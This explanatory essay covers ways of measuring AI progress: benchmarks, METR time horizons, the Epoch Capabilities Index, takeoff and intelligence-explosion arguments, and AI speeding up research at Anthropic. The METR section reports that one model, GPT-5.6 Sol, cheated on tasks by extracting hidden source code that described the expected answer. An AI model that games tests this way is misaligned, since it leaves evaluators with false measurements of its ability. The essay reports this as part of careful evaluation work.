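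Chip production is not keeping up with that rate either. Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* puts growth in the world's total AI computing capacity at about 3.3 times a year since 2022. New capacity now grows by 2.5 times a year, down from about six times in 2023. Training runs can outgrow the supply of chips for a while, because each uses only a small part of it. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had perhaps 10% to 15% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and it could take a larger share. Developers can also train for longer, which has provided about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018. But a run that goes on too long ends up with outdated chips and methods, so Epoch AI thinks that growth could slow after 2027.

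Training uses the same machines that serve customers. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that demand for model-generated text was growing much faster than the capacity to supply it, so a company that reserves a large data centre for months of training gives up a good deal of revenue.

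## Benchmark scores as a measure of speed

Computing power is an input to AI research, so people in 2018 used benchmarks to judge how fast the systems themselves were improving. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, for example 100,000 photographs and a key that lists what is in each. Every system gets the same tasks, so scores from different years can go on one graph, often with a horizontal line for human performance.

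### What can go wrong

No system can score above 100% on a benchmark, and in practice the limit is lower because answer keys contain mistakes. Curtis Northcutt and colleagues estimated in 2021 that at least 6% of the labels in part of ImageNet, the best-known photograph test, were wrong. Near the limit, even a much better system gains only a point or two.

Human baselines are often unreliable too. ImageNet's human error rate of about 5% comes from one researcher, Andrej Karpathy, who practised on 500 photographs and then labelled 1,500. A second person with less practice got 12% wrong. Networks overtook the second person in 2013 and Karpathy in 2015, so the date machines became "superhuman" depends on which person is used as the baseline.

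Test questions and answers can also leak into the training data when a model trains on much of the internet. In 2024 researchers at Scale AI wrote over a thousand new school maths problems in the style of a popular public set. Some models did clearly worse on the new problems, but the leading ones did hardly any worse. Leakage can therefore distort a ranking, though in that case it did not explain the best scores.

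The hardest flaw to correct is in the choice of tasks. Designers want a test that current systems fail and later ones might pass, because they learn nothing from any other test. Scores on a new benchmark therefore tend to start low and rise quickly, whatever is happening in the rest of the field. In April 2018 the Allen Institute for AI released a set of school science questions. The harder part contained only questions that two simple programs had both got wrong. By November the best score on that part had risen from 27% to 42%.

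Many important abilities had no benchmark. *Written Testimony of Jack Clark* (2018), prepared for a House hearing that April, reports that makers of self-driving cars kept their performance figures secret, robotics had no standard test environments, and nobody was coordinating checks on whether AI was ready for use in healthcare.

### The record in 2018

Clark also helped to produce the fullest collection of scores at the time, the annual report of a Stanford project called the AI Index (2018). With the figures that it lacks filled in from the papers that introduced the tests and the systems, the record looks like this:

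| Test | Early score | Best by the end of 2018 | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet (error, lower is better) | 28% in 2010 | under 3% | about 5% |
| SQuAD reading questions (F1) | 51.0 in 2016 | 93.2 | 91.2 |
| GLUE language tasks (average) | about 70 in May 2018 | 80.5 | 87.1 |
| English–German news translation (BLEU) | 2008 score | 3.5 times the 2008 score | no figure |

ImageNet results count an error only if all five of a system's guesses for a photograph are wrong. After the competition ended in 2017, the AI Index had to follow results on photographs whose labels were public, which makes it easier to tune a system to the test, even by accident. Benjamin Recht and colleagues checked for this in 2019 by collecting new photographs in the same way as the old ones. Accuracy on the first guess fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, so the old scores had overstated how well the systems performed.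 But the progress was real, since the systems that did better on the old photographs also did better on the new ones.

On SQuAD, the human score measures how closely one paid worker's answer matched those of other workers. Their disagreements were often only about how many words to include. BERT exceeded that score in October 2018. By then the test's designers had added about 50,000 questions that the paragraphs do not answer. A strong system that scored 86 on the old test scored 66 on the new one, because it had learned to find the most likely phrase but not to detect when there was no answer. Jia and Liang had found a similar weakness by adding one misleading sentence.

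GLUE scores rose the fastest of the four. The AI Index put human performance at about 90 and calculated that systems had closed roughly half the gap to that level in the few months since the test's release. Nikita Nangia and Sam Bowman measured human performance more carefully in 2019 and got 87.1, which networks passed that June. By then a harder replacement, SuperGLUE, was available, and it has its own entry in the AI Index's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2019* (2019). Networks passed the human score on SuperGLUE in January 2021.

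Measured progress in translation depends heavily on the scoring method. BLEU counts how many of the one- to four-word sequences in a machine's translation also occur in a human one. No fixed BLEU score marks human quality, since two good translators will choose different words. The top English–German score fell in 2017, which the AI Index attributes partly to the use of different articles each year. In March 2018 Microsoft announced that its system had reached human quality in translating Chinese news, based on people's ratings of separate sentences. Samuel Läubli, Rico Sennrich and Martin Volk repeated the comparison that year by asking professional translators to judge whole articles, and the translators preferred the human versions.

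The AI Index also listed human-level milestones, including a program that graded prostate cancer samples with 70% accuracy, compared with 61% for American pathologists. It warned that such results "say nothing about the ability of the systems to generalize to other tasks". That warning was fair for the other results but slightly too strong for GLUE, because one pretrained network could learn its nine tasks with little adjustment.

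### Two readings of one curve

On 18 December 2017 Chollet wrote on Twitter that "we've entered diminishing returns territory in 2016-2017" for most problems where deep learning had transformed the results, such as vision and speech. Marcus opened his critique with the remark the next month. Clark cited gains in the same two fields when he told Congress in April 2018 that progress, "if anything, is set to accelerate". ImageNet accuracy had risen from about 85% to 98% in five years, speech recognition had followed a similar path, and both used the same widely available methods and hardware.

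The winning error rates were 15.3% in 2012, 3.6% in 2015 and 2.3% in 2017. The error fell by almost 12 percentage points in the first three years and by little more than one in the next two. The time it took to halve, arguably a better measure when scores are near the ceiling, also grew, from about 17 months to three years. Chollet was right about this curve, and his view held up in later results. Accuracy on the first guess, which had more room to rise, went from about 84% in late 2018 to 91% in 2022.

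Clark based his conclusion not only on ImageNet but also on computer-generated images, sound and video, where the important new technique dated only from 2014. If one method keeps opening up new problems, the field can speed up even as progress on every older benchmark slows. GLUE, which appeared a month after he testified, was such a case. Clark's stated reason was that the tools were public and ran on common hardware. That is a reason to expect more research and more applications, but it does not show that the next problems would be as easy to solve as recognizing photographs had been.

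Chollet and Clark could therefore both be right, because Chollet meant problems that deep learning had largely solved and Clark meant problems it had yet to reach. The 2018 scores could not show how many problems of the second kind there would be. Each test had its own units and lasted a few years at most, so nobody could combine the scores into a single trend.

### METR's time horizon

The same difficulty makes forecasting from scores almost impossible. As *Interpreting the METR Time Horizons Post* points out, tests hard enough for the AI systems of a few years from now do not exist yet, so nobody can predict scores on them. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), by Thomas Kwa and colleagues at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, avoids this problem by placing easy and hard tasks on one scale, the time people need to do them.

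METR first collects tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They range from one-second questions, such as which of several files is a script, to projects of more than 20 hours. It pays skilled professionals to do them against the clock and averages the successful times. According to a review of the work, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, they earned bonuses for speed or success. Each model then attempts each task several times, and METR fits a curve to the results:

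P(success) = σ(β(ln h − ln t)), with σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ)

Here t is the time a human takes to do a task, h is the model's time horizon, and β sets how sharply the model's success rate falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and the chance of success is 50%. In the original paper, models succeeded 80% of the time on tasks about a fifth as long as h, which corresponds to a β of about 0.86. With that β, a model with a two-hour horizon would succeed on about 88% of 12-minute tasks and 12% of 20-hour tasks.

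The horizon measures how difficult a task is, not how long a model can work alone. Models usually finish tasks several times faster than people do. The 50% is an average across tasks, not the chance of success on each one. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon is a little over two hours. Of the tasks of about that length, GPT-5 always completed a third, always failed another third and had mixed results on the rest.

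| Model | Release | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | February 2019 | 2 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | about 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 hours 20 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |

The time horizon doubled more than 14 times in the seven years from GPT-2 to Opus 4.6, or about once every six months. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) estimates a doubling time of 196 days for 2019 to late 2025, and 131 days for the years since 2023. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that the figure was still about 129 days in October 2026. Nobody could have found this trend in 2018, because its first data point is from 2019.

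METR can no longer measure the newest models well. When it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that measured time horizons above 16 hours were unreliable. In June it tested GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated more often than any public model METR had evaluated with its usual software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR (2026) estimated a horizon of 11.3 hours counting attempts with cheating as failures, 71 hours excluding them, and over 270 hours counting them as successes. It considers none of these a robust measurement.

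Other evidence confirms that models had exceeded the test's range. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) found that agents could complete some software projects that would take experts days or weeks, if progress was easy to check. In one benchmark, agents have to recreate a complex program in another language without seeing its source code. They were much weaker at work that required strategic judgment.

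### Objections to METR's figures

METR agrees with many of its critics that its measurements are noisy. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours, and METR's David Rein told Understanding AI, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." *How to game the METR plot* points out that only 14 tasks covered the range from one to four hours, where the best models of 2025 scored. The topics of these tasks were public, so a lab could train for them, perhaps unintentionally.

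METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) tests this by leaving out the public tasks. Most models' horizons changed by only 5% to 10%, but Opus 4.6's dropped from just under 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on those tasks, and METR suspects that the model is good at a few of them. Whether or not that is the reason, a small number of tasks can considerably change a model's estimated horizon.

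The choice of curve can distort a model's estimated time horizon. When METR changed the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, which is better than it really did, its estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. Occasional failures on trivial tasks make the fitted curve slope more gently, which raises the estimate at the long end, where there are few tasks to constrain it. With other reasonable curves, the estimate for Opus 4.6 varies by a factor of about 1.5.

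Human completion times are uncertain too. *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* points out that METR listed the easy version of one task at 18 hours and the hard version at 10. METR had timed people on only 5 of its 31 longest tasks and estimated the rest. By METR's own analysis, four-fifths of such estimates are within a factor of four of the true time, and correcting for this noise might lower the leading models' time horizons by around 30%.

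These errors are large for any one model but small compared with the whole trend. Halving the horizon of Opus 4.6 would remove one of the 14 doublings. One of the paper's main authors makes the same point in METR's reply, writing that it makes no difference to the result whether GPT-2's horizon was half a second or three seconds (METR, 2026).

A more serious objection is that METR's tasks are unrealistic. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* makes this objection and argues that even experts have read too much into the results. The tasks are self-contained and come with clear instructions and automatic scoring, while most jobs involve other people and unwritten knowledge. In the original paper, models did much worse on messier tasks but improved on them at a similar rate. METR also found that horizons are 40 to 100 times shorter for work that involves looking at a screen and using a computer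 as a person would. By one estimate, Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in a real kitchen was about two minutes.

METR's graph is good evidence of how fast AI is improving at software tasks, but much weaker evidence about AI in general. METR's designers also tend to choose tasks that models might manage within a year or two, which they acknowledge could bias the results. In 2018, results in Go and image recognition gave a similarly favourable picture of AI progress.

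Some critics think METR understates progress. *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* argues that people also fail more often on long tasks, so it is unfair to demand the same 50% success rate from models at every length. If models were measured against people's own reliability, their horizons would grow faster than exponentially and become infinite by a finite date. The objection is reasonable, but the figure in the title comes to over 800,000 years of work, which no test could check. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* doubts that the available results are enough to distinguish one growth path from another. Forecasts depend heavily on that path. METR notes that in one well-known model, a single assumption about the shape of the growth curve can move the arrival of fully automated coding from 2028 to 2050.

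### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, introduced in October 2025, joins many separate benchmarks without using human times. It assumes that each model m has one overall ability C and each benchmark b a difficulty D, and that

score = σ(a(C − D))

where a describes how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with ability. A computer finds the values of C, D and a that best fit all the known scores together. Two models need not have taken the same test, as long as others link them. If GPT-4 took an old test and a new one, its two scores show how much harder the new test is, and one can then compare a model that took only the old test with one that took only the new.

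The formula also accounts for the ceiling on benchmark scores. On any benchmark, going from 97% to 98% takes as much extra ability as going from 50% to 60%. Saturated tests therefore still count a little, and harder tests count for more as models improve.

The units are arbitrary. Epoch AI originally set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so 20 points is the gap between those two models, which were released 14 months apart.

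One number for overall ability hides how uneven models are. A model that is brilliant at mathematics and poor at using a computer may score the same as one that is fairly good at both. The result also depends on which benchmarks go into the index. Anthropic calculates its own version, and Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, could not get a clear explanation of why it differs from Epoch AI's. Todd's best guess is that Anthropic's contains more coding and agent tasks, while mathematics drives Epoch AI's at the top end. One argument for a single number is that models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on the others, and without that pattern the formula would fit badly. But the index is biased towards tasks that a computer can mark, because the benchmarks in it are.

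### Whether progress sped up after 2024

METR's figures suggest that progress sped up. The time horizons of AI models doubled every 196 days over the whole period, but every 89 days for models released since the start of 2024. Horizons grow about 3.6-fold in a year at the first rate and about 17-fold at the second.

The size of the change depends partly on the tasks. In January 2026 METR enlarged its collection from 170 tasks to 228, which lowered its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, making the trend line steeper. Even with the old tasks, the doubling time since 2024 was 109 days, much shorter than the long-run figure. The scarcity of measured human times for long tasks is a bigger worry. METR's Tom Cunningham has pointed out that if METR has systematically overestimated those times, some of the acceleration is not real.

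Epoch AI's index sped up at about the same time. In an analysis from December 2025, a line with one bend, fitted to the best scores, rose about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 afterwards. The two measures share many models and both include a good deal of programming, so their results are not independent. But they use different tasks and mathematics, and together they are fairly strong evidence that progress sped up.

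The reinforcement learning that laboratories began adding to language models in 2024 is a likely cause of the recent speedup. *METR Time Horizons* estimates recent growth at about tenfold a year and forecasts that the pace will fall back in 2026 or 2027. Companies could increase this training very quickly while it used a small share of their computing, but they cannot increase it as quickly once it uses a large share.

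METR's figures show no such slowdown so far, since the doubling time Metavert reports for October 2026 is almost the same as January's. This is weak evidence, though, because METR can no longer measure the strongest models reliably.

One figure from the spring deserves little weight as evidence of a further acceleration. *Over eight months of progress in two* discusses Anthropic's version of the index, which rose by 15.7 points a year before Claude Opus 4.6 and by 67.4 afterwards. But the faster rate covers only about two months, from Opus 4.6 in February to Mythos Preview in April. The article's readings from the graph, about 153 and 161, imply a rate nearer 48 points a year. With so few data points, one unusually good model can change the slope greatly.

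*General capability* (Lewis, 2026) rejects the whole comparison. Saying that progress has sped up requires a scale with equal steps, like the degrees on a thermometer, and Lewis argues that no measure of AI has one. A higher score usually means a better model, but it doesn't show how much better. *General capability* gives the example of scientific breakthroughs, where a model that succeeded even occasionally would change the world and further gains in its success rate would matter much less.

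This is a good objection to statements such as "twice as fast" when they refer to intelligence as a whole. Even on METR's graph, a linear scale would show horizons growing by larger and larger amounts since 2019, as anything that keeps doubling does. The argument about 2024 is only over whether the doublings became more frequent. METR's unit at least has a meaning outside the test, because an employer knows what a day of a programmer's work is worth. But METR says a model with twice the horizon cannot take over twice as much of that work, because a model that needs help half as often will probably fail in more complicated ways, and each failure will take a person longer to fix.

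## Theoretical arguments about reaching and passing human level

Computing power and benchmark scores are evidence of how close AI was to human level, but nobody in 2018 had data on what would happen after that. The claim that human-level machines would lead to superintelligence therefore rested on argument alone. The best-known argument for it was already half a century old. Between October 2017 and February 2018, five widely read publications criticized or defended parts of that argument, and in 2026 some direct evidence came from an AI company.

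### The intelligence-explosion argument

In the mid-1960s, the statistician I. J. Good imagined a machine that far surpasses every person at all intellectual activities. Designing machines is one of these activities, so such a machine could design better machines than people can, and those could design better ones still. Good called this an intelligence explosion. He wrote that the first such machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make", provided it was docile enough to tell people how to control it. Chollet's *The implausibility of intelligence explosion* later opened with this passage.

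Good thought the explosion would "unquestionably" follow. In fact it needs several premises, most of which Bostrom examined in his book *Superintelligence* (2014):

1. People will build a machine that is better than they are at AI research.
2. The machine will use this ability to build a better one.
3. Each improvement adds more to the machine's research ability than it adds to the difficulty of the next improvement.
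4. Shortages that thinking cannot remove, such as too few chips or slow experiments, do not hold the process back.
5. No ceiling on ability lies just above human level.

If all five are true, machines pass from human level to far beyond it, probably quickly. This process could start without AGI, because a machine that could do only AI research would be enough.

Bostrom expressed the speed of improvement as "optimisation power" (the amount of skilled design effort) divided by "recalcitrance" (how strongly the system resists improvement). Once a machine does most of the work of improving itself, optimisation power grows with its ability. According to AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, he called a takeoff slow if it lasted decades or centuries, moderate if months or years, and fast if minutes to days. He thought a takeoff, if it happened, would probably be explosive.

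The philosopher David Thorstad finds little evidence for this in Bostrom's book. According to the Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of his paper *Against the singularity hypothesis*, many of Bostrom's examples describe how AI might improve rapidly without giving reasons to expect it. Others, such as the suggestion that a single insight about software might set off an explosion, restate the conclusion. Thorstad also accuses the philosopher David Chalmers, who published a version of the argument in 2010, of confusing intelligence with the ability to design intelligent systems. A machine might become much better at law and chemistry while its ability to improve AI hardly changed.

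### Whether each improvement makes the next one easier

A simple equation shows how much depends on premise 3. Let A be the ability of the best AI, and suppose that AI does all the research. Its proportional growth rate is then

(1/A)·dA/dt = k·A^(a − b)

where k sets the initial speed, a measures how strongly research output rises with ability, and b measures how strongly the difficulty of further progress rises. Each doubling of ability takes 2^(b − a) times as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes a year, the outcomes are:

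| a − b | Length of each doubling, compared with the last | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 1.41 times | 75 years |
| 0 | the same | 10 years |
| +0.5 | 0.71 times | 3.3 years |

In the last row, even an infinite number of doublings would take only 3.4 years. No real process does that, so the equation must fail at some point, but it could hold long enough for a machine to get far past human level. Good's reasoning fits all three rows equally well, including the first, where each generation of AI designs a better one forever but nothing that could be called an explosion occurs.

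In 2018, a person could accept that AI would one day do AI research and still reasonably expect slow progress afterwards. People disagreed about the size of a and b, and about whether a single equation for ability leaves out something important.

### Yudkowsky on warnings

Yudkowsky had argued since the 1990s that a takeoff would be sudden. In *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), he also argued that people would get no signal when AGI was near. He cited a 1960s experiment in which smoke entered a room where students were filling in forms. Of the students who sat alone, 75% reported the smoke, compared with 10% of those who sat with two actors who ignored it. Yudkowsky thought people watch each other to see whether alarm is acceptable. A fire alarm provides some evidence of fire, but it is useful mainly because everyone knows that everyone else has heard it,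 so nobody looks foolish for leaving.

He expected no comparable signal for AGI. He wrote that important inventions often "still seem decades away, five years before they show up", even to scientists in the field. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years off, and they flew in 1903. Enrico Fermi gave 90% odds against a chain reaction in uranium three years before he produced one.

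A commenter on MetaFilter replied that AI had the opposite problem, since it had been ten years away for as long as the commenter had been alive. This is a good objection, because Yudkowsky chose inventions that did arrive, while fusion power has seemed decades away since the 1950s and the people who said so were right. His examples show that an expert's feeling that a technology is far off is weak evidence, but not that AGI was close. This weakens forecasts like the "decades if at all" that Persons gave to Congress without much support.

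### Christiano's test

Paul Christiano, a researcher at OpenAI who had helped to develop training on human preferences, published "Takeoff speeds" in February 2018. He agreed with Yudkowsky that AI would eventually transform the world very quickly, but disagreed about what would come just before. Christiano argued that before anyone built an AI that was extremely good at improving AI, someone would build one that was mediocre at it. Companies would use the mediocre one to make money and speed up research, so the extremely good one would arrive in a world that AI had already changed a great deal.

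Christiano also proposed a test, under which takeoff is slow if world output doubles within some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Output has grown about 3% a year in recent decades, a rate that doubles it in about 23 years. Doubling in four years requires growth of 19% a year, roughly three times that of the best years of the twentieth century. His "slow" takeoff would therefore be the fastest economic growth in history, and Bostrom might well have called it moderate.

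Yudkowsky's main reason to expect a jump was human evolution. A human brain is about three times the size of a chimpanzee's and has much the same design, but only humans built rockets. A modest change in the brain apparently produced an enormous change in ability. Christiano replied that evolution had not been selecting chimpanzees for skill with technology. Once it began selecting for the relevant skills, progress was rapid because so much easy improvement was available. But AI companies try to make every model as useful as they can, so they should find the easy improvements early. Christiano's reading seems better for products that companies compete to sell, but it is weaker for an ability that nobody is aiming at or knows how to measure.

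Christiano gave a fast takeoff a probability of about 30%. A later comment in *A slow takeoff might still look fast*, evidently by him, raises the figure to 40–50% and includes some simple arithmetic. In its example, AI can replace human workers, so total output is human output plus AI output, and AI output triples every year. World output first doubles in a year when AI output goes from 100% to 300% of human output. Over the previous four years, AI output grew from almost nothing to 100%, which together with ordinary human growth had already doubled the total, so takeoff was slow. If AI output grows much more than threefold a year, the one-year doubling comes first. At tenfold growth, it starts when AI output is only an eighth of human output, with no four-year doubling beforehand.

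Christiano's test measures the economy, not AI itself. A comment in *Heretical thoughts on AI* points out that slow economic effects do not imply a sudden jump in ability, because AI could improve gradually without much effect on output. Building permits and medical trials could delay the effects for years. Failing the test because of such delays would not show that Yudkowsky was right about how AI improves.

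In 2021 Christiano and Yudkowsky found that they disagreed about how likely an AI was to reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025. Christiano said 8% and Yudkowsky at least 16%. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached that standard in July 2025. The result favors Yudkowsky, but it should shift an observer's odds between their views by only about a factor of two, and both had thought it unlikely.

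### How often technology jumps

AI Impacts published "Will AI see sudden progress?" on the same day as Christiano's essay. Katja Grace, who led the group, reviewed about a dozen arguments for a jump and found none convincing. She started from the view that most technologies improve step by step, so anyone who expects an exception should have a particular reason.

By 2020 AI Impacts had found ten exceptions, events that each brought more than a century's progress at the earlier rate on at least one measure. The first atomic bombs released thousands of times more energy per kilogram than any earlier explosive, an advance equal to several thousand years of previous progress. The first transatlantic telegraph cable cut the time to send a message from days by ship to hours.

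The atomic bomb used a new source of energy, and it could not work without a minimum amount of uranium or plutonium, because a smaller amount cannot sustain a chain reaction. An intelligence explosion resembles a chain reaction only if research ability has a similar threshold, and Grace saw no good sign that it does. A feedback loop can also start weak and strengthen over years, so premise 3 could be true without any jump.

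She also discussed DeepMind's Go programs, which Yudkowsky had cited as an example of a machine passing human level in days. The training run took days, but Go programs had been improving for decades, and DeepMind had spent years on the project. She also distinguished a program's ability from its usefulness. A chess program that improves smoothly is useless for winning the world title until it is slightly better than the champion. In AI research, ability might likewise rise steadily while the amount of work a company can hand over to AI rises suddenly.

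AI Impacts searched historical estimates of world output for growth as abrupt as a fast takeoff by Christiano's definition. It found plausible cases only in prehistory, around the spread of farming, when the estimates are little better than guesses. A fast takeoff would therefore be unusual, but this history is weak evidence of how likely one is once machines can do research, because no earlier period of growth had such machines.

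### Chollet's objections

Chollet published his essay in November 2017 as "The impossibility of intelligence explosion" and later softened the title to "implausibility". Crivello's *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants* reproduces Chollet's own summary. Chollet argued that intelligence is always fitted to a situation, and that a brain is one part of a system that includes a body, other people and a culture. In his view, the environment limits what people achieve more than their brains do, and most human intelligence sits outside the brain, in books, tools and institutions, so a cleverer brain in the same surroundings would achieve little more. He noted that most people with extremely high IQs do nothing extraordinary.

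His boldest claim concerns premise 1. He argues that because billions of human brains have existed and none has designed a greater intelligence, a single human brain "is not capable of designing a greater intelligence than itself" (quoted in Mind Matters, 2018). Someone in 1900 could have used the same reasoning to conclude that people cannot build aeroplanes. The claim also fails to refute Good's argument, which does not need one person to design the first machine. A company could then run that machine in thousands of copies that share their results, which is much closer to Chollet's civilisation than to his lone brain.

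Yudkowsky answered the point about surroundings in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). He argued that the brain matters too, since chimpanzees raised among people do not become scientists, and that differences between humans are a poor guide to the effects of a much larger difference.

Chollet's best objection is about premise 3. He argued that science is already a self-improving system, since discoveries yield better instruments and methods for making more. Yet the number of scientists has grown exponentially while progress has been roughly steady. Easy results run out, and larger groups spend more of their time on coordination.

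The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues had found that keeping up the regular doubling in the density of computer chips took 18 times as much research effort as in the early 1970s. Over some twenty doublings, each one took around 15% more effort than the last. Chollet was right that progress gets harder, but the same figure can be used to argue against him. Better chips do not make human researchers more numerous or faster. If the researchers were programs running on those chips, each doubling would allow twice as many of them, while the next doubling would take only about 15% more effort. In the equation, a would be 1 and b only about 0.2, well within the range that gives explosive growth. Yudkowsky had made this kind of argument for years. However, researchers also need factories, equipment and test runs, and those would not double at the same time.

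### Pinker's objections

The psychologist Steven Pinker discussed superintelligence in *Enlightenment Now* (February 2018). Much of his argument is about whether it would be dangerous. He argues that a very intelligent machine need not want to conquer anything, because intelligence is skill at reaching goals and does not determine what those goals are. That could be true whether or not AI was on a path to superintelligence.

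Pinker thought recent progress in AI came from faster chips and more data, not from a better understanding of intelligence, so he did not see it as a step toward general intelligence. He also denied that intelligence is a substance that machines can keep accumulating to gain ever more power over the world. People gain knowledge by proposing explanations and testing them, and a machine that thinks a million times faster would still have to wait for the results of its tests.

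The point about chips and data proved a poor guide to the following years, when both produced much more general systems without an agreed theory of intelligence. The point about testing, which concerns premise 4, is much stronger. Nobody can deduce the side effects of a new drug. But how long a test takes depends on the subject. A new way of training a neural network can often be tried on a small network in hours, entirely on a computer. Pinker's argument is therefore a good reason to doubt that a superintelligence would master biology in a week, but a weaker reason to doubt that AI could speed up AI research.

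### Observations that would separate the positions

All of these writers could agree about every system that existed in 2018. Their forecasts differ about later events:

| Observation | Whose position it would support |
|---|---|
| World output doubles within four years, and only later within one | Christiano |
| One project goes from ordinary to far ahead of everyone while AI is still a small part of the economy | Yudkowsky |
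| AI does most AI research, but progress is no faster than before | Chollet |
| AI improves quickly at what computers can check, and slowly wherever it has to wait for the physical world | Pinker |

Some of these arguments are compatible. For example, AI could greatly speed up its own development and still have to wait years for results from medical trials.

World output does not yet help, because it is still growing by roughly 3% a year. Revenue at the leading AI companies is growing much faster. Todd calculates that it grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in the part of 2026 for which data were then available. If revenue tracked AI output, and AI output kept growing eightfold a year until it reached a sixth of human output, the takeoff would be fast by Christiano's test. But few companies or industries keep growing at such rates as they become large.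 Revenue is also a poor measure of output, and Todd thinks AI is probably worth more than customers pay, because open models force prices down.

### How much AI research AI does

The observation in Chollet's row can now be checked, because laboratories give their models much of the work. *When AI builds itself*, by Marina Favaro and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, gives the most detailed figures. In May 2026 Claude wrote more than 80% of the code Anthropic merged into its main codebase, compared with a few per cent before February 2025. The typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024.

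Favaro and Clark say that eightfold almost certainly overstates the gain. Code is also only one input to research. If 80% of a job becomes ten times as fast and the rest does not change, the whole job becomes

1 / (0.2 + 0.8/10) ≈ 3.6

times as fast, and even instant coding could not raise this above five. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. Anthropic has run into it, since people cannot review code as fast as Claude writes it.

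In a survey of 130 research staff in March, the median answer was that they produced four times as much as they would without AI. People are bad at judging this. In a trial that METR ran in 2025, 16 experienced programmers took 19% longer on tasks with AI tools than without, but afterwards believed the tools had made them 20% faster. The tools have improved a lot since then, but self-reports are probably still unreliable. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* takes the claim to mean that the company would be as well off if it had no AI but its staff did everything, including meetings and thinking, four times as fast. The article considered that very unlikely in the spring of 2026.

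Controlled tests show more clearly which parts of research AI can do. At each release, Anthropic asks its model to speed up a program that trains a small network. Claude Opus 4 made it about three times faster in May 2025, and Mythos Preview about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times faster. In another experiment, agents worked on how a weak model can supervise a stronger one. In about a week, two researchers had closed 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's result and the best possible one. The agents closed 97% in 800 combined hours of work, using $18,000 of computing, though their method did not carry over cleanly to full-sized models.

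In both cases, people chose the problem and how to score it. Anthropic also tested judgment by asking models for the next step at 129 moments when a researcher had gone down a wrong track. The judge, another copy of Claude that could see how the session had turned out, preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the researcher's 64% of the time, up from 51% for a model five months older. But when the researcher had chosen well, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time, so the models would often replace good decisions with worse ones and cannot yet run the research.

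### METR's assessment of Anthropic

In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR set out to measure how much AI was speeding up progress, as distinct from how much of the work it was doing. METR's staff spent eleven weeks with the company's internal data and interviewed about fifteen employees. They took no payment, which is important because most information on this subject comes from the AI companies, as Chan and Huamani (2026) point out in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, and Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public.

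METR concluded that since October 2025 Anthropic had been improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), scores on Anthropic's version of the Capabilities Index had risen 1.9 times as fast in the later period, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. With models from all developers included, the estimate was 1.4. METR suggested that either Anthropic's earlier scores had been too low or other companies fit their models more closely to the benchmarks.

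METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but thought other factors had probably contributed to the speedup in late 2025. Readers cannot check most of this because Anthropic removed the majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying that the evidence could help other developers.

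Reasoning models may instead explain at least part of the speedup. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found that two separate trends best fit three of four measures, with reasoning models improving two to three times as fast as earlier models. The fourth measure showed no acceleration. People devised the new use of reinforcement learning that produced reasoning models. But these models were already common before October 2025, so they explain the faster trend since 2024 better than they explain a further doubling a year and a half later.

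METR's finding is the best evidence so far against Chollet's forecast that self-improvement would leave the pace unchanged. But it comes from one company in one year, and from the kind of work where answers are easiest to check. The lower end of its range is also close to no acceleration.

### Researchers, computing power and what a doubling implies

Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that doubling the overall rate of progress would require speeding up the people doing the work by much more than that. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment. Models improve through more training compute and better algorithms. If the two had contributed equally and only algorithms sped up, algorithms would have to improve three times as fast to double the overall rate. Allowing for uncertainty, Cotra uses a range of two to three times.

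Better algorithms in turn need both researchers and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, research output is proportional to

√(labour × experiment compute)

and tripling it with the same computing power takes nine times the labour. A faster pace also uses up the easy ideas sooner, which raises the requirement further. Cotra's estimate is that Anthropic's researchers now work as if they had ten days for every day that passes outside. Anthropic staff informally report about twelve. The agreement is interesting, but self-reports are too unreliable to count as confirmation.

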